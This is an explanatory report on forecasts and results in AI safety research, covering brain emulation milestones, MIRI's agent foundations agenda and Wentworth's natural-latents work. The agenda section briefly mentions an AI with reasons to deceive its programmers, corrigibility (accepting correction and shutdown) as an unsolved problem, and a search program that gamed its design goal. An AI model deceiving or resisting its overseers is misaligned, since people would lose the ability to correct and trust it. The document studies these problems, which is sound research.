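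The simulated worm in BAAIWorm (2024) senses a chemical and zigzags toward the source, and its movement changes what it senses next. The model has 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and its builders checked the behaviour of five against electrical recordings from real ones. They adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity looked like a real worm's, so that resemblance is partly built in. The zigzagging is better evidence that the model is accurate, but it is only one behaviour. The synapses never change during the simulation, so the simulated worm can't learn.

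Another approach is to train neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its earlier activity, without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms, and their predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly errors fell as they added data, they estimated that reaching two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

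Schons argues that people read too much into the lack of a working worm emulation. A crawling worm bends so much that software loses track of its neurons, which makes it harder to record than some larger animals. This is a fair explanation for the missing data, but it doesn't explain why simulations lack neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule. The worm has more than 300 kinds, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

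### Flies that walk and groom

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a model of the whole adult fly brain in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the team stimulated the taste neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in patterns that matched real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced part of the grooming circuit. This is a real result because the model relied mostly on the connectome, and the researchers had not fitted each neuron separately. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, socialise or learn.

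In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a similar model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms with 91% "behavior accuracy", and calls it the first animal with a working digital brain. That figure means little without a list of the behaviours tested and a rule for what counts as a match.

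The walking may also be weak evidence for the brain model. The 139,255 neurons come from a map of the brain alone, but the neurons that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, so other software had to turn the brain's output into steps. If that software could already produce a walking gait, the walking is little evidence for the brain model, though the choice of when to walk or turn might still be some. The male fly map includes the nerve cord, so later models can avoid this problem.

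Eon's fly can't form memories, so it isn't an emulation in the roadmap's sense, because Sandberg and Bostrom required an emulated invertebrate to learn. They also defined an easier milestone, organism simulation, in which a model based on typical data for a species controls a body in an environment. BAAIWorm and Eon's fly are both partial organism simulations.

Validation is still at an early stage, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that the field has no standard way to judge an emulation. The best new test is ZAPBench, from March 2025. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain, and other groups can now compete to predict the fish's neural activity. ZAPBench is a good test of prediction, but a model could do well on it for the wrong reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests of behaviour in a body and of how a model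 responds to switching particular neurons on or off.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who had started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, said that a simulated human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took up related goals with roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website.

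In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow approach. The project's leaders then shifted the emphasis from simulating a brain to building shared computing tools, data collections and brain atlases. The project closed in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. According to the same website, Markram's earlier Blue Brain Project produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

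Markram missed his ten-year deadline of 2019. He would also have missed a 2023 deadline, counting ten years from when the funding arrived. The Human Brain Project's goals changed because other neuroscientists objected to the plan, not because AI progress overtook the project. Their doubts about whether the plan could work look justified.

### The dates people propose now

In 2019 the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, held a workshop to begin reviewing the 2008 roadmap. According to its *Oxford Roadmap Review*, this was preparation for an updated version with the Future of Humanity Institute. A different group eventually reviewed the whole field in the 2025 report. Schons, who led that project, then gave his own dates and budgets.

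| Brain | Cost | Date | If things go worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | about $100 million | 3 to 8 years, or about 2029–2034 | not estimated |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | ten times the cost, 10 years later |
| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. They depend on someone funding the work and on the small brain working first. With his error bars, the human date could slip to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, which fits reasonably well with the median of 2064 in Sandberg's 2014 model. His budget is harder to follow, because he also estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his optimistic figure for the entire emulation. He may expect prices to fall a long way by the 2040s, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

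Other plans are more modest or have a different aim. The US National Institutes of Health wants to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. By comparison, Robert McIntyre suggested in 2023 uploading a human within five years, which would also be by 2028. In November 2026 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and on doubts about its feasibility. A model that imitates recorded activity may be useful, but it is an emulation only if it also copies the mechanisms that produce the activity.

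Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce risks from AI. He thought that AI built from human brains might share human values, but he is less sure now because AI is advancing so quickly. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of a particular person. This is a drawback for the plan Salamon described, in which emulated researchers would do thousands of years of safety work, because it requires people who keep their expertise and can learn more.

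*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more pessimistic. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, with very little chance that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. The memo estimates that even if superintelligent AI did the research, an emulation would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, because preparing and scanning tissue takes time. Each of the first emulations would also need 20,000 high-end AI chips on the memo's central estimate, so 1% of the world's projected AI computing power in 2027 could run only 50 of them at normal speed. On these numbers, AGI is likely to arrive before emulation can serve as a route to safe AI, although the date Sandberg forecast for emulation itself has not yet passed.

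### Whether money explains the delay

Supporters of emulation can argue, with some justification, that nobody has seriously funded it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and the memo puts dedicated funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The zebrafish project behind ZAPBench has cost more than $10 million since 2019. A new effort to give more biologists access to connectome technology has $19 million, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Schons proposes putting $100 million into a single programme to record, map and model one small brain, which nobody has yet done.

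But this reply doesn't justify the roadmap's dates, which assumed a budget only for the computer. The computer industry had plenty of money, but the required computer still cost more in 2019 than the roadmap had assumed.

The Human Brain Project also counts against the reply, because it had about ten times the funding Schons wants for a fly or fish emulation. Defenders can say that the project started building large models before anyone had the data to constrain them, and that the same money would achieve more now. That is plausible, but it implies that the obstacle in 2013 was a lack of knowledge as well as money.

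Mapping supports the reply best, because teams with steady funding and a clear goal finished the fly connectomes and cut the cost per neuron by a factor of more than 100. Extra microscopes and staff can speed up scanning and proofreading. It is much less clear that researchers could learn how to infer a synapse's behaviour from its appearance, or how to record every neuron deep inside a living mammal's brain, just by having more money. The memo estimates that $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times the field's current annual spending, but argues that it would speed up progress by a smaller factor.

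Emulating the worm would be a fairly cheap way to test whether a lack of money has held back brain emulation. Worms cost little to keep, and an ordinary computer can simulate all of a worm's neurons. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments but published no budget. If a well-funded project collected those measurements and still could not produce a simulated worm that behaves and learns normally, the failure would be hard to blame on a lack of money.

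## Agent foundations: what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected and reported

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hoped to work out mathematically how to build a new mind that people could trust, whereas supporters of brain emulation hoped to copy minds that already have human values.

MIRI has published statements about its aims since 2000, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It set nearly all its target dates in the first few years, when it planned to build a superintelligent AI itself. After turning to mathematics, it published lists of problems instead of dates, so the fairest way to judge that work is to count how many it solved. The judgements of success and failure are mostly MIRI's own, though they have often been harsh.

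### Plans to build it by 2010

In January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, published *The Plan to Singularity*. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of intelligence greater than a human's. He planned to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He set a target of 2010 and said that 2005 would be better (Yudkowsky, 2000).

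He added that 2010 was not the most likely date. In 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI. He wanted the AI by 2010 because he feared that nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would soon make it possible to wipe out humanity. His mailing-list announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, gave 2010 as the target "assuming we get started soon".

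Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Within six months, he had moved his forecast more than a decade earlier. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky (2001) expected the Singularity in about 2008, with a range up to 2020, and thought 2025 was ridiculously late.

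His main reason was that he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain needs huge numbers of them to do jobs that a fast computer could do one step at a time.

The institute published a similar guess in 2001, which Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. The institute said its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", with the date depending heavily on funding. In another early statement, Yudkowsky said he would have a reasonable chance of succeeding by 2005 if somebody gave him $100 million a year, but nobody did, so that schedule is untested.

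The institute started developing Flare, a programming language for the project, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In 2005 Yudkowsky still hoped that a very small team of brilliant programmers could build the AI using a new theory of his. By 2020 neither the institute nor anyone else had built a superhuman AI, so the unconditional forecast was wrong even at the latest date in its range. The needed-by date was wrong too, since no nanotechnological war had happened.

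Garfinkel argues that these failed forecasts are a reason not to defer too much to Yudkowsky's later predictions about AI, though he admits to selecting unfavourable examples. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was barely out of his teens and that the institute called its date "only a guess". Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The forecasts were still wrong, but they are weak evidence about MIRI's later mathematics, which had a different aim and was mostly done by other people.

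These dates were also for building a superintelligence, which the founders more or less assumed would be safe. They thought at first that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so they wanted to build it as fast as possible. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption by about 2003, and the institute turned to making AI "Friendly", meaning that it would have good goals and keep them as it improved itself.

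MIRI also became much more cautious about dates. In an overview from about 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it declined to forecast when such AI would arrive. It thought nobody could confidently predict AI within the next several decades or rule it out.

### The turn to mathematics

In 2013 the institute took its present name, cut back on public outreach and prioritised mathematical research. MIRI (2013) hoped that researchers would eventually turn all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done for the concept of information. It gave the "Löbian obstacle" as an example of a problem that was already clear enough to treat mathematically.

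Suppose an AI will build a smarter successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will also act on proofs, so the AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove this about itself in general. It can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. An AI that relies on proof can therefore fully trust only successors that use a weaker formal system than its own. Each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last, which makes this a poor basis for self-improvement.

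MIRI already had one encouraging result, the paper "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, four researchers produced the core of it at a one-week workshop in November 2012. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The researchers showed that a language can come very close if it uses probabilities. For example, if a sentence has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the statement that its probability lies in that range can have probability 1. They proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but had no way to compute one.

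MIRI ran more workshops in 2013, partly to find people to hire. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress and no one else would, and he expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the research. By June 2014, in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, he was more confident in this direction and wanted to invest more in it.

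MIRI had not completely given up on building an AI. Its stated mission in 2013 was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact and, "as necessary", to build such an intelligence with "humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would not have to build one.

### What the 2014 agenda promised

MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014, with six supporting papers listed in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In 2016 it renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda about machine learning.

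Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought testing would never be enough. In one experiment, a search program meant to design an oscillator instead turned circuit-board tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A superintelligent system could find much stranger shortcuts, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand why a design would work before anyone relied on it.

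The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few people were studying and that ordinary AI research might not solve. It also looked for problems that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers is a bad choice for designing an AI that doesn't deceive them.

The agenda gives no delivery dates and no estimate of its probability of success. Soares and Fallenstein said that smarter-than-human AI was likely to be decades away, and that their work should help whether such AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. They promised only that the research would make it easier to build aligned systems later. This modest claim is almost impossible to score, since even a small insight might make something easier, so the agenda's list of problems is a better standard.

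### Logical induction

The most important result was *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016. It answers a question about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but nobody has had time to work out.

Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin will land heads, but it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. On that assumption, the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7 must be 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Nobody can calculate that digit, so 10% is a more sensible answer. An AI that reasons about its own code would face questions like this constantly, because it can't run all of its future calculations in advance.

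Garrabrant and his colleagues imagined a market in mathematical statements. A contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. Each day a theorem prover settles a few more statements, and traders buy and sell contracts on the rest. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs (formally, ones that run in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

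Suppose a program prints 1 for every input, but proving this for input n takes 2ⁿ days. On day n the market sets a price for the statement "the program prints 1 for input n". If that price kept falling below 90 cents, a simple trader could buy one contract, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and then buy another. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk, and its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing these statements below 90 cents. The same argument applies to 99 cents or any other price below $1, so the prices approach $1. By day 50, the price for input 50 might already be close to $1, even though the proof is about three trillion years away.

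If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, then by a similar argument the price of each possible digit approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor can also price statements about itself, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". Traders could profit from a price clearly below 50 cents, which would make the statement true, or from one clearly above, which would make it false. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that no trader can profit from the difference.

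The paper also contains an algorithm for running such a market. Each day, the algorithm combines the traders, with limited budgets, into one large trader and looks for prices at which this trader can't make a profit, however the open questions turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly with the price. The algorithm was a big advance on the 2012 result, which had proved only that suitable probabilities existed.

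The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so a logical inductor could have terrible beliefs for the first million days. The day 50 example is therefore optimistic.

 

Logical induction doesn't explain how to turn beliefs into decisions. Suppose a program has to choose between $5 and $10, and can reason about its own code. If it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because any "if" statement with a false condition is true. A badly designed program can find a proof of this statement and take the $5 because of it. Garrabrant and his colleagues left open how an agent should reason about choices it won't make.

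### Results against the list

| Topic in the 2014 agenda | Goal | Main public results by 2020 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Sensible probabilities for unproved statements | Logical induction | A practical algorithm |
| Decision theory | An ideal rule for making choices | Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other; functional decision theory | An account of choices the agent won't make |
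| Vingean reflection | Grounds for trusting a smarter successor | Partial ways around the Löbian obstacle; logical inductors that trust their own future beliefs | A method for real systems |
| Realistic world-models | A theory of learning for an agent that is part of the world | Reflective oracles; Cartesian frames; infra-Bayesianism | A full theory |
| Corrigibility | An AI that accepts correction and shutdown | A precise statement of the problem; evidence that simple fixes fail | A design that works |
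| Value learning | A way for an AI to learn what to value | Mostly descriptions of the problem | A method |

MIRI produced a fairly complete theoretical answer on one of six topics, partial answers on three, and little more than a clearer question on the other two. By the categories in the earlier table of outcomes, the agenda was partly delivered.

The two newest entries on world-models date from 2020. Cartesian frames, by Garrabrant, is a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth, as is normal for any reasoner smaller than the world it is trying to understand.

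None of this has become a standard part of how companies build or test AI. This counts less against the work because Soares and Fallenstein had said that explaining why a practical system works would have to wait until such systems existed. But it does leave little evidence so far for the central claim that this theory would make alignment easier.

### The 2017 directions and the 2020 verdict

In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new set of projects that involved more engineering. Its strategy that November was to help a responsible team build a "minimal aligned AGI", just capable enough to end the period in which AI could cause human extinction.

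MIRI described the new research in 2018. Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The result often works very well, but nobody fully understands why. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would be transparent from the start, and planned to write software to test its ideas quickly. It published aims but no schedule, and decided to keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help people build dangerous AI sooner.

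In December 2019, MIRI thought it was making "steady progress" but found the concrete results disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) reported that progress had been limited and that its leaders were looking for something better. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and others stayed to try to rescue the work.

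Lack of money doesn't explain the failure. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million that year. MIRI also skipped its usual winter fundraiser to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

Soares's verdict covered only the research directions that began in 2017, though some readers took it to mean that MIRI had given up on agent foundations. The same update praised Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year, and a MIRI employee later told a confused reader that the organisation was not scaling back agent foundations.

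However, MIRI had already moved much of its effort away from agent foundations in 2017. In 2022 the same employee wrote that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment, and that its leaders did not see a significant amount of hope in any research direction they knew of. They saw a "tiny scrap of hope" in several, which was enough for MIRI to fund them but not to concentrate on them.

### Policy before research

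In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities would be policy, communication and research, in that order. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far more about how to control it.

MIRI gave two main reasons for its new priorities. It had become more pessimistic about anyone finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it had thought. One staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI was still best at research.

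MIRI also published a rare numerical forecast, based on a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023. The median estimate for AGI was 9 years away, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. One researcher said 52 years. The median date has not yet arrived, but the forecast is a big change from 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein thought smarter-than-human AI was likely decades away.

Soares and Yudkowsky had by then concluded that people should not try to align superintelligence at their current level of ability. They preferred to make humans smarter first, for example through brain emulation, and let the smarter humans solve alignment. This would require a very long halt to AI development, given how far away emulation is.

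Later in 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, whose members continued their work elsewhere. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a representative said it was hard to use MIRI's past to judge its future projects because they would be unlike anything it had tried before except the book. That is reasonable for MIRI's past mathematical research, but it leaves donors with very little evidence for judging the new projects.

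### Did the research fail, or was it too slow?

Soares's 2020 statement supports both explanations. He wasn't sure whether the 2017 project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He also said that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

One explanation can be true without the other, because the same research can be in time or too late depending on when AGI arrives. MIRI never published an estimate of how long its project would take, so outsiders can't work out how late it would have been.

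Some evidence supports the "too slow" reading. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, which would be odd if they had found a fatal flaw. Soares also wrote that the field was working to a deadline, and that sufficiently slow work was worth abandoning for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems.

Slow progress can be a sign that an approach is wrong. MIRI had almost four years, plenty of money and a design that was supposed to allow quick experiments, yet its own staff found the results disappointing. It has not since announced that it made the approach work. Outsiders can't examine the unpublished work to judge whether it was a good idea that needed more time.

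On balance, "abandoned as failing" best describes the 2017 research directions, though short timelines made MIRI quicker to give up on them. This description is easier to believe because MIRI chose it over a more flattering one. The 2024 change looks more like a plan overtaken by AI progress, since by then MIRI's main complaint about technical research was that it would not produce results in time. Neither label fits logical induction, which achieved its intended goal.

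### Whether basic research should have dates

Many researchers would object to judging this kind of work by dates. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that people who work on very hard problems learn to look for an easier question they would have to answer first anyway. They hedge if someone insists on knowing how long the original problem will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the best earlier mathematicians could say almost nothing useful about how far away the proofs were.

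Soares and Fallenstein's agenda uses computer chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching a tree of possible moves. Nobody in 1836 could have forecast the 114-year gap, because nobody knew what idea was missing. Logical induction, however, arrived less than two years after the agenda, and a cautious forecaster in 2014 might easily have put it decades too late.

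Deadlines can also distort research. A team that has promised a theorem by a certain year has a reason to choose an easy one, but MIRI was looking for important problems that others had neglected.

This is a good argument against treating a late theorem as a broken promise, especially when nobody promised one. It is a much weaker argument against judging research by the date it was needed, because research can come too late even if its timing was impossible to predict. Soares relied on this point when he gave up on the 2017 project.

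A research programme can make smaller forecasts even when the final result is uncertain. In 2017 MIRI could have written down what it hoped to know by 2020, with a probability for each item, and published the list later if secrecy was a concern. Outsiders could then have compared the list with Soares's verdict. Some people in agent foundations have given rough odds, including John Wentworth in *The Plan*.

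## Yearly self-reviews by agent-foundations researchers

MIRI's leaders judged their 2017 project at the end, and outsiders had no earlier estimates to compare with that judgment. By contrast, John Wentworth, an independent agent-foundations researcher, published *The Plan* in December 2021 and has reviewed it every December since, so readers can see how his expectations changed.

The original plan was to clear up the basic confusions about what agents are, then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth expected to progress faster than MIRI because he thought MIRI had focused too narrowly on designing an AI with particular properties. He wanted a theory of agents in general, which he could check against bacteria, markets and neural networks that already exist.

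### Five Decembers

| Instalment | Time to a solution | Chance of success | Expected next | Reported a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 years (disclosed in 2022) | better than 50% | Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | No such algorithms, but theory ahead of expectations |
| 2022 | 7 years | | Algorithms based on a new proof; a 40% chance that the field converges on decoding neural networks within 1–2 years | Natural latents; tests on an image generator under way |
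| 2023 | | | A simple product, if the image tests worked | An image editor that did not work very well; more theory |
| 2024 | | below 50% | Another image-generator project | A search for the next "foothold" |
| 2025 | | | Finding that foothold | |

Wentworth disclosed in the 2022 update to *The Plan* that the eight-year figure had been his private estimate. He had allowed about three years for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice, with some overlap. On that schedule, he would have the concepts by the end of 2024 and a solution by the end of 2029. He considered this optimistic, and in his public odds he allowed for things going worse.

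In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he called natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and described the search for the next one as "wide open". At the end of 2025, the conceptual work was therefore about a year behind his private estimate.

The 2024 update to *The Plan* implies a much bigger change. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell thought they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. If "on track" meant finishing within ten years, the work would take 30 to 40 years at their existing pace. Wentworth never gave that figure, and he thought the speed-up was plausible because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his output.

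His odds fell below 50% mainly because he had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon agree on the right questions and tools. In 2021 he had called such agreement crucial to his optimism and expected it within about five years, which would be about now. In 2022 he thought the agreement was forming, and gave the 40% forecast in the table. If we count that forecast as a miss, its Brier score is 0.16. The forecast was fairly sensible, though the optimism around it proved wrong.

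His expectations about AI changed too. At the end of 2024 he guessed that the excitement about OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, was overblown. If he was right, he expected AGI in about ten years and, within the next year or so, an AI winter (a slump in interest and funding), which didn't come. If he was wrong, he expected AI that could improve itself on its own within two to three years, by the end of 2027 at the latest. He had planned to change strategy when 18 to 24 months remained, so that forecast meant switching by mid-2026. The 2025 update gives no timeline for AI, and in it he planned to stay with the foundations "until very late in the game".

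### What a natural latent is

Wentworth's central idea is that some abstractions are natural, meaning that very different minds would settle on them because of how the world works. His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion, so details of the starting positions soon become useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. A superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would have to rely on the same summary as a human physicist.

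If concepts like "tree" or "human" are natural in this way, an AI should have them too. Researchers could then look for a suitable concept inside the AI and make it the AI's goal, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

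- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0, where H measures the uncertainty that remains.
- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither observation tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × P(X₂|Λ).

Suppose a machine prints cards in pairs. Both cards in a pair have the same colour, red or blue at random, and each has its own random digit. The colour is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and it is the only thing the cards share. The first card's digit is not one, because the second card doesn't reveal it.

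Suppose Alice explains the cards by their colour, while Bob makes the same predictions using a different variable. If Bob's variable did not determine the colour, he could still learn something about one card by seeing the other, so his variable would not fully explain the connection between them. It must therefore determine the colour, though it may also contain other information.

This guarantee holds only for natural latents. If Alice's variable also included the first card's digit, Bob could use the whole second card as his variable, and nobody could work out Alice's digit from that. Wentworth and Lorell proved the result in both directions, along with a version for conditions that hold only approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare in practice.

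The theorem relies on the demanding assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations and divide them up in the same way. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent. The theorem shows only that Bob's variable contains the information, not how to find it in a neural network with billions of parameters.

### Tests on real systems

The practical results are much weaker than the theorems. In 2022 Wentworth and another researcher tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that switch on and off, but the attempt "basically did not work". An experiment on a small network that generated images of handwritten digits went better.

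In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor. They hoped that changing natural latents inside an image generator would let a user make edits such as moving one person's head. They tried the easiest and crudest method at each step, expecting useful feedback even if the project failed. The project failed, and they learned so little from it that they called it "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of work on simulating fluids also produced nothing notable.

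The larger goals have not been reached. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth described a "grand theorem" that would show that structures inside trained systems tend to match natural abstractions in their environment. Researchers would then know where in a network to look for a concept. The theorem could also lead to a "pragmascope", an instrument for measuring which parts of an environment most minds would treat as things. At the end of 2025 he still listed basic gaps, including how networks represent abstractions and how to derive the laws that connect them.

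### A proof that failed

Natural latents also have a looser definition, in which neither observation has to determine the latent exactly. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin give similar estimates of its bias, but neither reveals it exactly. Latents that fit this definition are easier to look for in data, but the theorem about Alice and Bob uses the strict definition.

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof meant to show that whenever a loose latent exists, a strict one exists with similarly small errors. They expected almost all their later work on natural latents to build on this result.

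The proof relied on a result from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, where they claimed that replacing a latent with a version drawn from only one of the observations would increase the error at most ninefold. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe working through the proof to gain experience and finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours.

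The argument shrank all the errors and then dropped terms that seemed negligible. But some of the probabilities shrank just as fast, so the dropped terms could matter. For example, 0.002 and 0.001 differ by only a thousandth, but one is twice the other. Harwood and Gillen found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later one in which it could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases before but dismissed them as numerical errors.

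They checked the counterexample, accepted it and posted each attempt to repair the result. At one point they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". About two weeks after the discovery, Lorell used a different measure of error to prove a similar result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The new errors are at most five times the sum of the old ones, but he wasn't sure this was the right measure.

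They never managed to repair the original proof, but they published a new one in August 2026, so their fears now look too pessimistic. The theorem about Alice and Bob did not depend on the faulty step because it uses the strict definition from the start.

### What outsiders dispute

In comments on the 2024 update, several readers questioned Wentworth's decision to study image generators instead of language models. One argued that images are a mess of pixels, while text already comes divided into concepts such as "chair". Wentworth replied that he cares about physical chairs and people, and that pixels have a simpler relationship to them than words do. In his view, how a mind gets from raw data to "chair" is one of the main things to explain. This is a reasonable way to develop the theory, but it leaves open whether the results will carry over to language models.

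The comments on the 2025 update are harsher. One reader thought Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, lumping together particular objects and categories such as "tree". Another saw a better understanding of "some extremely toy cases", but guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, and later said the number might be nearer 1,000. The first reader thought this far too dismissive and rated Wentworth's thinking about alignment very highly, though not this part of it.

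A more serious objection is that concepts like "love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds are built. The gas example works because physics destroys the same information for every observer, but there may be no similar reason for an AI to share our idea of humour. If so, the theorems could all be correct and still not help anyone give an AI human values. Wentworth had partly conceded this in 2022, when he described the question of which goals an AI's own concepts could express naturally as an empirical one.

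### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, has reviewed her plans less often. She set out a learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and published a status report in 2023. The agenda's goal is to prove guarantees about agents that learn, such as that an agent will eventually do almost as well as if it had understood its environment from the start.

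By 2023 the main progress was infra-Bayesianism and its extension to agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world. Kosoy also described a way for an AI to infer its user's values and act on them, but this was still hypothetical. Much of the remaining work concerned algorithms efficient enough to run, since a guarantee has little practical use if the agent needs an impossible amount of computing power.

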